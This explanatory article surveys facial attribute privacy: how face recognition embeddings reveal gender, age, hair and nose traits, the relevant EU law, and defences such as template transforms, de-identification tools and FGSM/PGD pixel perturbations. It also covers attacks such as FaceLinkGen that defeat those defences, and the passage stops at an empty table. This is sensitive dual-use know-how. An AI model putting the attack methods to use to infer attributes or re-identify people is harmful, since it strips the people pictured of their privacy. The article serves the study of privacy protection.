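# Hiding facial attributes such as hair, nose, age and gender from recognition systems

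## What a face reveals and where a defence can act

Facial attribute privacy concerns the traits that software can infer from a face, such as gender, age, hair colour or nose shape, and ways to prevent that inference. The field developed alongside face recognition, which is easy to confuse with attribute prediction. Face recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with other images of them, while attribute prediction assigns the face to a category shared by many people.

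A woman with blond hair and glasses uploads an unedited portrait from her phone to a platform. Detection software finds the face, then aligns, scales and crops it to a standard frame. A face recognition network turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding, designed so that photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. (ArcFace, a widely used network of this type, turns a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers.) A network that condenses an image into numbers this way is called an encoder. The system's operator stores the embedding, sometimes after transforming it further, as the woman's template. To compare another photo with hers, the software computes its embedding and accepts the two as the same person if the lists are similar enough.

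An attribute classifier, a model that predicts a trait such as "wears glasses", can work on the picture itself or on the embedding or template made from it. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that works on the picture. It needed about 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor to locate a face and extract the features from which it decides each attribute. A classifier that works on embeddings or templates needs no picture, so anyone who holds the template database, lawfully or after a theft, can run it even if the operator has deleted every photo.

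### Attributes, soft biometrics and the CelebA labels

An attribute is any nameable property of a face, such as blond hair, a pointed nose, glasses or an age group. Soft biometrics are attributes, such as gender, age and ethnicity, that describe a person without uniquely identifying them. In *PrivacyNet*, Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020) add body mass index and health characteristics to these, and note that the biometric literature uses "gender" and "sex" interchangeably, as it does "race" and "ethnicity". A gender label in this field is usually a binary judgement about how someone looks in a photo.

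Much of the research takes its attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. According to its project page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with 40 yes-or-no labels. These include four hair colours (black, blond, brown and grey), bald, wavy hair, big nose, pointy nose, eyeglasses, wearing hat, moustache, young, male and attractive. A professional labelling company assigned the labels.

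A claim to have hidden a pointy nose is much harder to verify than a claim to have hidden eyeglasses, because people agree much less about which noses are pointy. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled the same 1,000 images. They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about pointy noses in 490, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. CelebA's own labels show the same pattern. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, the two pointy-nose labels differed in 860 pairs and the two eyeglasses labels in 10.

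### Why an embedding gives attributes away

Recognition networks retain information about attributes such as gender and race even though they are trained only on identity. Liu and colleagues noticed this early on. They trained a network to tell some eight thousand celebrities apart, then averaged the faces to which individual units responded strongly, moderately and weakly. For some units, the average face changed from one gender to the other across these response levels, and for others it changed in race.

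Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) carried out the widest survey of the effect in *Beyond Identity*. They computed templates with ArcFace and with FaceNet, an older network that produces 128 numbers, and trained one classifier to predict 113 attributes from the templates alone. Of these attributes, 40 came from CelebA and 73 from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They trained the classifier on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, with no person in both parts. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the "yes" faces and the "no" faces, so guessing scores 50%. They called an attribute easily predictable if the score passed 90% on all test faces, and predictable if it passed 90% only on the half of the predictions the classifier was most confident in. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hard to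 predict.

| CelebA label | Balanced accuracy from ArcFace templates | Balanced accuracy from FaceNet templates | Images in 1,000 on which two annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.4% | 98.9% | 23 |
| Eyeglasses | 90.6% | 97.3% | 3 |
| Blond hair | 90.1% | 91.9% | 101 |
| Young | 83.6% | 85.5% | 169 |
| Big nose | 75.8% | 77.4% | 286 |
| Pointy nose | 69.3% | 71.7% | 490 |

The accuracies in the table come from Terhörst and colleagues and the disagreements from Wu and colleagues. Hair colour, beards, make-up and glasses change from one photo to the next, so a recognition network ought to ignore them, but Terhörst's team was surprised to find them easier to predict than the geometry of the face. They left the reason open. Noses may have been hard to predict partly because of the labels. For LFW, which scores each attribute on a sliding scale, the team kept only faces with a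 clearly high or clearly low score, and pointy nose moved into the easily predictable class. Low accuracy also does not prove that a template is free of an attribute, since the classifier may have failed to find the pattern. The same caution applies to every defence that relies on a classifier's failure as evidence.

Deleting a few of the numbers will not help much either. Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, took a network trained only to verify faces, froze it, and trained a single classification layer on its embeddings with 9,000 photos. On 1,800 photos of other people they could still classify both gender and ethnicity accurately after discarding 90% of the features. With all the features, a neural network reached 97.7% for gender, where guessing gives 50%, and 98.8% for ethnicity in three groups, where guessing gives 33%. (The measurement was the starting point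 for a method of removing both attributes.)

The attack also takes little computation. *ArcFace Knows the Gender, Too!* (Farzaneh, 2021) used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates deep learning, to predict gender from unmodified ArcFace embeddings with 96.4% accuracy. The whole process, including computing the embedding, took a quarter of a second per image on a laptop processor.

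### The harms and the law

Farzaneh presents this ability as a convenience, since advertising platforms do better if they can show "gender-appropriate ads". But *Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2020) lists user profiling and discrimination as possible misuses, and Mirjalili and colleagues observe that people who enrol in a recognition system may not want it to sort them by demographic group. When face data given for one purpose, such as unlocking a door, ends up serving another, the usual term is function creep.

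European law only partly protects the attributes a face reveals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. Gender, age and hair colour are not in that category. The regulation also requires businesses to tell people why they are collecting data and restricts its use for other purposes. *Gender Privacy* (2018), an earlier paper by the three researchers behind PrivacyNet, cites this rule as background and describes extracting age, gender or race without consent as a possible violation of privacy. The EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. That list also omits gender, age, hair colour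 and glasses, so the ban does not cover a company that guesses them from a portrait. Both laws also depend on somebody noticing a breach, which is hard when the inference happens on a server that the person in the photo will never see.

### Where a defence can act, and who runs it

A technical defence can change the image, the features that leave the phone, or the stored template.

Changing the image is the defence easiest for the woman to use. She can run a tool over the portrait before she uploads it, so that any later system works from the altered version. Some tools add a perturbation, a small bounded change to the pixel values that misleads a classifier. Others redraw the face, often with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. A platform could apply the same tools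 after upload, but it would already have the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey protective perturbations in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, and most of the face-photo filters they list run on the user's device before upload.

If an app needs a server to process a face, the user's phone can run the first layers of the network and send only the resulting features, filtered to keep little beyond what the task needs. The picture stays on the phone. The app's developer has to cooperate, because the part of the network on the phone has to work with the part on the server.

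Many template methods run on the recognition system operator's side, not on the user's device. The operator receives an unaltered photo, computes the usual embedding, removes an attribute such as gender, and stores the result. The person in the photo has to trust the operator to do this, but gains protection if the database later leaks or changes hands. The arrangement suits operators because, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPER*, retraining the recognition network would change every embedding and force everyone to enrol again, whereas transforming the embeddings afterwards leaves the network unchanged. Mirjalili and colleagues alter images instead, arguing that a bare template is useless to a human examiner and will not work with future recognition software. In what researchers call privacy-preserving face recognition, by contrast, the user's device converts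 the face and the server receives only a protected template.

### What each side knows

In the white-box setting, a defender has the classifier she wants to mislead and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. In the more common black-box setting, she cannot look inside it, so she computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of her own choosing. She then depends on transfer, meaning that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the real target. Zhang and colleagues stress that black-box is the demanding test for a protective tool, because people uploading photos can almost never inspect the service that will process them.

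The same terms describe how much an attacker knows about the defence. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers two black-box attackers. One is a service provider that follows the rules but studies whatever it receives, and the other is a scraper that collects photos from the web and tries to link them to people. Both can run the protection tool on a set of faces they choose and collect before-and-after pairs. This is a modest assumption, since attackers can use any protection tool that is open to the public. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that security should depend on a secret key and not on keeping the method secret. *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier work on hiding attributes had broken this principle by testing only against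 attackers with limited knowledge of the defence.

### How to read the numbers

Suppose a laboratory tests a protected recognition system on 1,000 pairs of photos that each show one person twice and 10,000 pairs that each show two different people. The system accepts 950 of the same-person pairs, so its true match rate is 95% and its false non-match rate is 5%. It also accepts 10 of the different-person pairs, a false match rate of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. The true match rate and the false match rate mean little separately, because a looser similarity threshold raises both. If the laboratory loosens the threshold until the system accepts 980 same-person pairs and 200 different-person pairs, the false non-match rate and the false match rate are both 2%. The value at which these two rates are equal is called the equal error rate.

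The equal error rate is a convenient but lenient measure, since few operators would accept a rate of 2%, which lets in one impostor in fifty. Terhörst and colleagues recommend a false match rate of 10⁻³ or lower in their protocols, following Frontex, the European border agency, and Öztürk and colleagues test at rates down to 10⁻⁴. A defence that seems harmless at the equal error rate can still seriously impair recognition at these stricter settings.

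Suppose an attacker tries to predict gender from 1,000 protected templates, 900 of men and 100 of women. A classifier that always predicts "man" is right 90% of the time without using the templates at all. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is only 50% for this classifier, because it gets 100% on the men and 0% on the women. That is chance level for two classes (for four classes it is 25%). An attacker who gets 720 of the men and 60 of the women right scores 80% and 60%, so the balanced accuracy is 70%.

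Leakage is the score of the strongest attacker tested. If four attackers reach 52%, 55%, 61% and 70%, the leakage is 70%. The attackers must train on protected templates after the defence is finished; beating the classifier used to build the defence does not count. They must also be tested on people who were not in their training data, because an attacker who already holds a labelled template of a person can match a new template to that person and look up the attribute.

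### Two opposite aims

Some defences hide attributes but keep the person recognisable. A bank customer, for example, could still log in with her face, but the bank's software could not tell her age. Mirjalili and colleagues trace this idea to Othman and Ross's *Privacy of Facial Soft Biometrics* (2014), which aimed to suppress gender in a face image while keeping the image usable for automatic matching. Othman and Ross morphed each face with another, which Mirjalili and colleagues describe as a face of the opposite gender. Gradually increasing the second face's share of the mixture weakened the gender cues, while a face matcher could still link the result to the original person. Othman and Ross described their experiments, which used a single database, as preliminary, and they aimed to defeat only an automated gender estimator.

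Other defences, known as de-identification, change attributes so that the person is no longer recognisable. A tool might alter the hair, the nose and the apparent age in the woman's portrait until a face search engine no longer connects it with her other photos. The aim is to defeat the matcher, though often her friends should still recognise her at a glance. A fall in the true match rate from 95% to 10% would therefore be a success for de-identification, whereas it would ruin a tool that hides gender for somebody who logs in with her face.

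## Why attributes are easier to single out than identity

Any defence needs a target, a quantity computed from the face that the defence can push in a chosen direction. For an attribute such as eyeglasses, the target is easy to find. The attribute has a name, so a user can ask a tool to hide it, and it has only two possible values. Anyone can use the labelled images in CelebA to train a classifier that gives a photo a single score for "wears glasses". The tool lowers that score until the classifier's output changes to "no glasses", and running the classifier again shows whether it worked.

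Identity, unlike an attribute such as gender, has no fixed list of values. A recognition network learns from a fixed set of people, but operators then use it on people outside that set, so it outputs an embedding rather than a class. Whether two embeddings count as the same person depends on what other photos exist and on the threshold the operator chose. *Face De-identification*, a survey by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), defines the goal as R(X) ≠ R(F(X)), meaning that the recogniser R must return a different identity for the altered image F(X) than for the original X. The formula doesn't specify which identity to move towards, and R may be any recognition system in use. A tool also can't hide identity by covering one region, because the cues include the distance between the eyes, the width of the nose and the way dozens of such measurements combine.

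An attribute is also easy to reason about because it has few possible values. Cao and colleagues point out that, because attribute labels are binary, designers can use older privacy rules such as k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. A tool can count how many people in a collection are labelled "female, brown hair, no glasses" and edit labels until at least k people share that combination.

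### One bit against thirty-three

An attribute label carries much less information than an identity. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A binary gender label therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a label with four ethnic groups at most 2. If one photo in twenty shows glasses, a label for glasses carries only about 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, since 33 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, people.

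Telling everyone alive apart takes 33 bits, but a face may hold more or less than that. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) collects earlier estimates, which range from 2.6 bits, enough to tell six people apart, to 55 bits, far more than enough for everyone alive. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) estimated how many people two early networks, FaceNet and SphereFace, could tell apart. It found about 100,000 at a false match rate of 1%, but only 70 at 0.001% on photos taken in uncontrolled conditions. Recognition has improved a great deal since then.

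A defence that hides gender has to remove at most one bit and can leave everything else alone, whereas one that hides identity has to remove most of what distinguishes a person. If a tool removed 23 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person among eight billion, a searcher would still have 10 bits, enough to narrow the search to about eight million people. If it removed only 10, about a thousand candidates would remain, and a place name in the caption might be enough to identify the right one.

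A single attribute is small and separable, but a long list of attributes roughly describes an individual. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) tested how well attribute labels identify people without any image, using the annotations of a face collection called MAAD-Face. With all groups of attributes combined, a classifier given only the labels reached 85.31% accuracy at deciding whether two sets of labels belonged to the same person.

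### Attributes that change and attributes that stay

Hair colour and glasses occupy a known part of the picture, and a person can change them quickly. As the previous section showed, recognition networks only partly ignore them. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) found in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* that embeddings are arranged partly by hair colour, and even by image contrast, although the training labels contain only identity. The networks ignored some attributes more than others.

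Signs of gender and ethnicity are spread across the face. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) summarises anatomical studies in which nose length, breadth and projection differ on average between men and women, and nose breadth differs between populations. Repainting the hair leaves these differences in place. To hide gender, a tool must make small changes across the whole face, including the parts that a recognition network uses to tell one woman from another.

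An attribute's permanence matters as much as its location. The woman's gender label is the same in every photo of her, but her hair may be blond in one and brown in the next. Age is in between, since it changes slowly but still differs between photos taken decades apart.

### Why a template that identifies a person also reveals her gender

Öztürk and colleagues use this permanence in a short proof. Let Y be the identity, C an attribute with one fixed label per person, and R the stored template. Suppose that R determines Y, so that anyone who sees the template can work out whose it is. Y determines C, because each person has one label, so R also determines C. Information theory writes this as H(C | R) = 0, meaning that the template leaves no uncertainty about the attribute.

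If an attribute C were perfectly removed from a template R, the two would be independent. Seeing the template would not reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the attribute, so H(C | R) would equal H(C), which is greater than zero for any attribute that takes at least two values in the population. But a template that identifies people perfectly also determines their fixed attributes, which makes H(C | R) zero. Such a template therefore cannot be free of those attributes, and removing one completely must reduce recognition accuracy.

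Suppose a system gives each of two women and two men a two-digit template, and the first digit happens to encode gender.

| Person | Gender | Original template | Template without the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Woman | 00 | 0 |
| Beth | Woman | 01 | 1 |
| Carl | Man | 10 | 0 |
| David | Man | 11 | 1 |

The system makes no mistakes with the original templates, but the first digit reveals the gender. Deleting that digit hides gender completely, because a template of 0 is equally likely to belong to Anna or Carl. But Carl can now log in as Anna, and David as Beth. The system accepts two of the six possible pairs of different people, a false match rate of 33%. No other code that hides gender completely has a lower false match rate for these four people, because each template must belong to a woman and a man equally often.

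The four-person example exaggerates the loss of accuracy. With 500 women and 500 men, a perfect code would make each woman indistinguishable from one man, which produces 500 false matches among 499,500 pairs of different people, or 0.1%. With a million people, the rate would be one in a million. The proof establishes that some accuracy must be lost, but not that the loss must be large enough to matter to a bank. Actual methods lose far more accuracy because no real embedding stores gender in a separate digit. In a comparison by Öztürk and colleagues, their own method, TEMPER, did best, accepting 82.4% of same-person pairs once gender prediction had fallen close to chance.

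The proof covers only attributes that are fixed for each person. Anna is the same person with and without her glasses, so a template can ignore glasses without losing anything that identifies her. Hair colour and make-up can also change, so in principle a template could leave them out completely and still allow perfect recognition.

For the same reason, testers measure leakage on people the attacker has not seen. An attacker with a labelled template of Anna can match her next template to it, and no removal method can stop this without also breaking recognition. But a method can prevent the attacker from learning a general pattern, such as "templates of women tend to look like this", and applying it to strangers.

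### How much of identity is demographic

The proof establishes that identity and fixed attributes overlap, and experiments give some idea of how much. In *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis*, Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic (2020) built KANFace, a collection of 41,036 still images of 1,045 public figures at ages from 0 to 100. They tested whether age and gender could be removed from a recognition embedding without ruining it. They wrote each embedding as a sum of one part for identity and one part for each unwanted attribute, with the parts at right angles to each other. They then trained the split against age and gender classifiers to make those classifiers as uncertain as possible, while the identity part still had to recognise people.

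The team removed age from the embeddings, especially for faces under 18, but could not remove gender without lowering recognition accuracy. This difference fits the proof. No combination of person and age appeared in both the training and test photos, so the network had to recognise people at ages it had not seen, and ignoring age helped. Gender was constant for each person, so it helped to tell people apart. However, the evidence that age was removed is limited to two-dimensional plots in which young faces no longer cluster as tightly. The team did not train a new attacker on the cleaned embeddings.

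Howard and colleagues studied five commercial algorithms whose templates they could not inspect, so they worked from similarity scores. They compared photos of 333 volunteers from a 2018 test run by the US Department of Homeland Security with earlier photos of the same people, and averaged the scores for each pair of volunteers. All five algorithms gave higher scores to pairs of different people who shared gender and race. The team then used principal component analysis, which breaks a table of scores into separate patterns ordered by how much of the variation each explains, and measured how strongly each pattern grouped people by gender and race.

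Demographic grouping accounted for 10% of the variation in scores on average, ranging from 6% to 14% depending on the algorithm. Only about 14 of the 333 patterns showed statistically significant grouping, including the two largest in every algorithm. Patterns without significant grouping made up 62% of the variation. When the team rebuilt the scores from those patterns alone, strangers of the same gender and race scored as less similar, but the gap between same-person and different-person scores also narrowed. The team called the loss modest and concluded that vendors could build algorithms that ignore demographic features, at somewhat lower accuracy.

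The 10% does not measure leakage. A label that needs at most one bit can be encoded in a small share of the variation, and Morales's team, as the previous section described, could still classify gender after discarding 90% of an embedding's features. Howard's team trained no attacker and had no templates to train one on. Their most useful comparison is with an iris recognition algorithm run on the same volunteers. Demographic grouping explained less than 2% of its score variation, and two strangers of the same gender and race scored no higher than any other two strangers. Someone who already has Anna's record can still learn her gender from her iris template, as the proof requires. But her template does not resemble those of other women, which is the condition that attribute removal tries to create for faces.

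### Identity as a single vector

A serious objection to treating identity as the harder target is that a recognition network already condenses identity into one list of numbers, and a generator can draw a face from such a list. If a tool can replace the list and keep the rest of the picture, it has singled out identity without specifying any individual feature.

Cao and colleagues describe the standard design. One encoder, usually a ready-made recognition network, extracts the identity vector. A second encoder extracts everything else, and a generator combines the two into an image. These papers call the second part "attributes", by which they mean pose, expression, lighting, background and whatever else the identity encoder leaves out. Gender need not fall cleanly into either part.

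*A Systematical Solution for Face De-identification* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a recognition network to encode identity and a second encoder to capture expression and pose. A pretrained generator, StyleGAN, draws a face from the combined code. Feeding in a different person's identity vector produces a face swap that removes the original person's identity completely. A second mode keeps the original identity vector but shifts the combined code slightly, so that the face looks much the same to people but less like the original person to a recogniser.

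*IdentityDP* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the identity vector instead of swapping it. The amount of noise depends on the privacy budget, ε, which comes from a mathematical framework called differential privacy. Smaller budgets mean stronger protection. For any two input faces, the probabilities of producing a given noisy vector differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The generator then combines the noisy vector with eight layers of unaltered features from the original photo, so beards, rare hairstyles and glasses survive. Microsoft's Azure Face service classified 91.5% of altered faces as different people from the originals at ε = 1.1, but only 1.1% at ε = 800. The paper recommends a budget between 5 and 15 and uses 6, which gave 90.8% on high-resolution celebrity photos.

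The formal guarantee is much weaker than these rates suggest. At ε = 6 the permitted factor is about 400, which excludes very little. The guarantee also covers only the noisy vector. Wen and colleagues extend it to the finished image because further processing of a protected output cannot weaken the protection. That principle does not apply here, since their generator also receives the unprotected features of the original photo.

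Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, tried to change the identity vector with so little visible effect that friends would still recognise the person. They acknowledge that identity and appearance are strongly correlated, so changing the identity normally changes the face too. Their tool, PerceptFace, uses a small network to move the identity vector away from the original. During training they penalised visible changes to the eyes, lips, nose, eyebrows and skin, weighting each region by how sensitive people are to changes in it.

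The protection rate was between 90.7% and 98.9% on four open recognition models, and at least 99% on the commercial services of Amazon and Face++. To test human recognition, 30 participants tried to pick out all the photos of a named celebrity from sets of nine, where PerceptFace had altered one of the celebrity's photos. They included the altered photo in 513 of 564 valid answers (90.96%). The photos showed famous people, mostly from the waist up, so hair, clothes and build helped. Wang's team regard such context as part of how friends recognise each other.

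These tools show that a designer can target identity as a recognition network represents it. They don't show whether the vector holds all of a person's identity or only the part that one network has learned to extract. Wen and colleagues assume that disturbing the vector in one network's space will disturb it in every other network's. Their criticism of a rival method, CIAGAN, is also relevant to the overlap between identity and attributes. CIAGAN borrows another person's identity, and they say it worked well only when that person had the same gender and a similar age and make-up.

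### FaceLinkGen

Guo and colleagues tested the assumption by training a recogniser on protected faces. Their attack, FaceLinkGen, starts with two copies of one ArcFace network. The teacher copy stays fixed and computes embeddings from original photos. The student copy receives protected versions of the same photos and learns to produce the teacher's embeddings.

The team attacked two families of defence. The first was privacy-preserving face recognition, represented by three systems. PartialFace discards the coarse visual content of a photo and shuffles the rest. MinusFace subtracts a reconstruction of the face from the photo and shuffles the remainder. DecoyFace replaces the information needed to rebuild the face with that of another person. It has no public code, so the team reimplemented it from its paper. They trained on 30,000 people and tested on 2,000 others. A generator called Arc2Face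 then generated a new portrait from each recovered embedding, and the team used Face++ and Amazon to check whether it showed the original person.

In a second test, described in an appendix, the team attached a small classifier to the trained student to predict soft biometrics. They trained the combined model for ten epochs on FairFace, a face dataset labelled by age, gender and seven racial groups. The model predicted all three attributes directly from the protected data, without generating an image of the face.

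| Input | Portraits accepted by Face++ | Portraits accepted by Amazon | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 93.5% | 68.6% | 56.6% |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 89.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| Unprotected photos | – | – | 94.3% | 71.3% | 60.3% |

Protection lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by less than five percentage points even in the best case. This is expected from the proof, since all three systems must keep identity to work. The acceptance rates are somewhat inflated because the team compared each portrait with the photo it was made from. Against a different photo of the same person, Amazon accepted 78.4% of portraits for MinusFace, 89.0% for PartialFace and 41.9% for DecoyFace, compared with 92.6% for portraits made from unprotected embeddings.

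The experiment also showed that an earlier test was too weak. The MinusFace and PartialFace papers had reported that a network trained to undo the protection failed to recover faces. Guo's team reproduced this failure with the original training recipe, and Face++ accepted none of the MinusFace reconstructions. When they added a normalisation step and a better optimiser to the same kind of network, Face++ accepted 99.8%. Only DecoyFace withstood the improved network, which rebuilt the decoy's face instead of the user's.

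The second family was de-identification tools that keep a face recognizable to friends. The student learned from two photos of each person, matching each protected photo to the teacher's embeddings of both originals. A smaller part of the training preserved its performance on ordinary photos. The team used only 2,048 training images of 1,024 people because some of the tools are slow. They searched for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 photos, nearly all unprotected, and counted how often the top result was the right person. The first two columns of figures below apply when the tool had protected either the search photo or the gallery photo, and the last applies when it had protected both.

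| Tool | Top result correct, ordinary recogniser | Top result correct, FaceLinkGen | Both photos protected, ordinary recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% |

TIP-IM and Protego add perturbations to a photo, while WDP alters it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The last column shows a weakness that can be exploited without a special attack. PerceptFace changes a person's identity in much the same way in every photo, so that person's protected photos match one another. A searcher who learns the name behind one photo therefore knows the name behind all of them.

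Private face recognition tries to keep the information machines use to recognise a person and discard what humans use, while de-identification tries the reverse. Both families of methods require the two kinds of information to be separable, but Guo and colleagues hypothesise that in natural faces they overlap so strongly that a trained model can recover either one from the other.

The evidence is strong for private recognition, because the systems kept an identity signal and Arc2Face could generate a recognisable face from it. The de-identification results have another possible explanation. The student trained on each tool's output, so it may have learned to undo that tool's particular alteration without relying on the cues that humans use. The pseudonym effect makes this plausible for PerceptFace. The team says the separation is probably impossible, but that its evidence does not prove this.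 One remedy it proposes is a secret key, which would stop attackers from producing their own training pairs.

### Does hiding attributes hide the person?

If attributes are the easier target, a de-identification tool might try to hide a person by changing enough of them, as AnonymousNet does. It edits labelled attributes so that their distribution resembles the population's, then adds a perturbation. Wen and colleagues compared it with their own tool, IdentityDP, on CelebA. People could see that AnonymousNet's faces differed greatly from the originals, especially when it changed the gender, yet Azure Face classified only 29.5% of them as different people, against 90.5% for IdentityDP. The test shows that a recogniser can match faces despite changes that would mislead a human viewer. Wen's team also concluded that general attributes are not directly related to identity, which goes too far,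 given how well a full list of labels identifies people.

This is partly because of which attributes such tools change. Cao and colleagues complain that most of them concentrate on attributes with a large effect on appearance, with little regard for how private those attributes are. Their example is hair colour, which greatly changes a portrait but in their view is not very private. Hair colour is also something a recognition network has learned to discount. How private an attribute is depends on the person, though, and a woman who has dyed her hair to avoid a stalker would consider hair colour more private.

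De-identification tools also fail as a substitute for attribute hiding. PerceptFace keeps the apparent age and gender so that friends still recognise the face, and Guo's team did not test de-identification tools for soft biometrics because those tools retain them on purpose. In the evaluation in Invisible-Face, a perturbation method described in the next section, eight de-identification tools hid the attributes in under 3% of cases.

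## Pixel perturbations against attribute classifiers

Researchers first studied pixel perturbations, which are usually too slight for a viewer to notice, as attacks on image classifiers. They call an altered image that fools a classifier an adversarial example. A privacy tool uses the same kind of attack to protect the person in the photo, who alters the image, or has somebody alter it for her, to mislead the company running the attribute classifier.

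### How to compute a perturbation

Classifiers learn by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the classifier's answer matches the correct label and large when it doesn't. During training, software calculates how a small change in each of the classifier's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A perturbation tool keeps the weights fixed and makes the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value. An entry is positive if raising the value would raise the loss, and negative if lowering it would.

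Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the photo, y the correct label, J the loss and ∇J its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the size limit, ε. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value move two steps on that scale. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, it helps to change every pixel by the full amount, even those that have little effect.

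A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "wears glasses" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the woman's portrait scores 0.6. The tool lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 2/255 × 0.01, or about 0.00008. All 10,000 together lower it by about 0.78, so the score falls to about −0.18 and the answer changes to "no glasses".

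Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its effects would mostly cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.008, a hundredth of what the tool achieved, so adding grain to a photo does not hide an attribute. The tool's shift also grows in proportion to the number of pixel values in the image. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 of them, and with weights of the same size the score would move by almost 3.

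Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes that large would be easy to see in a photo, but people could still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear in this simple way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's behaviour changes along a straight line from an image, and found more changes in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, whereas the linear explanation assumes they share one. The arithmetic above still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but in a deep network the gradient is no longer accurate once the pixels change.

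Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started it from random points within the limit on pixel changes. After each step, PGD moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel with an original value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. If steps of 2 take it to 108, it stays there while the gradient points upwards, but it can come back down if the gradient reverses.

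Mądry's team ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points on each of ten test images, five from each of two datasets. The final losses for each image were similar, which suggests that PGD gets close to the highest loss that any gradient-based method could find. PGD remains the standard test of a classifier's resistance to attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

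### Changing some attributes and keeping others

FGSM and PGD push against one loss and don't control what happens to the rest of the face. Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, cite earlier experiments in which flipping "wearing lipstick" also flipped "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Their own method lets the user choose which attributes to change and which to keep, and it can also hold identity fixed. It looks for the altered image T that minimises

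f(T) + ‖I − T‖² + D(Id_I, Id_T)

The second term is the sum of the squared differences between the original image I and the altered one. It replaces the fixed limit on each pixel with a penalty on any change. The third term is the distance between the features that a face recognition network computes from the two images, and the team includes it only when the altered image must preserve the person's identity.

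The first term, f(T), handles the attributes. The tool sets a target answer for each one, which is the opposite answer for an attribute to hide and the current answer for an attribute to keep. It then adds up, over all the attributes,

max(−c, highest rival score − target score)

Suppose the classifier gives the woman's portrait 0.9 for "glasses" and 0.1 for "no glasses", and she wants to hide the glasses. The target is "no glasses", so the term starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the margin c set to 0.1, as in the team's experiment with five attributes, the term falls until "no glasses" leads by 0.55 to 0.45. She also wants to keep her blond hair, which scores 0.8 against 0.2. The term for hair is already at its minimum of −0.1, so it has no effect unless the changes made for the glasses reduce the lead of "blond" below 0.1.

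Chhabra and colleagues used up to 10,000 rounds of optimisation and a classifier built on VGGFace, a face recognition network. On the 19,962 test images of CelebA, they changed gender, smiling and attractiveness together:

| Attribute | "Yes" faces classified correctly, before | After | "No" faces classified correctly, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
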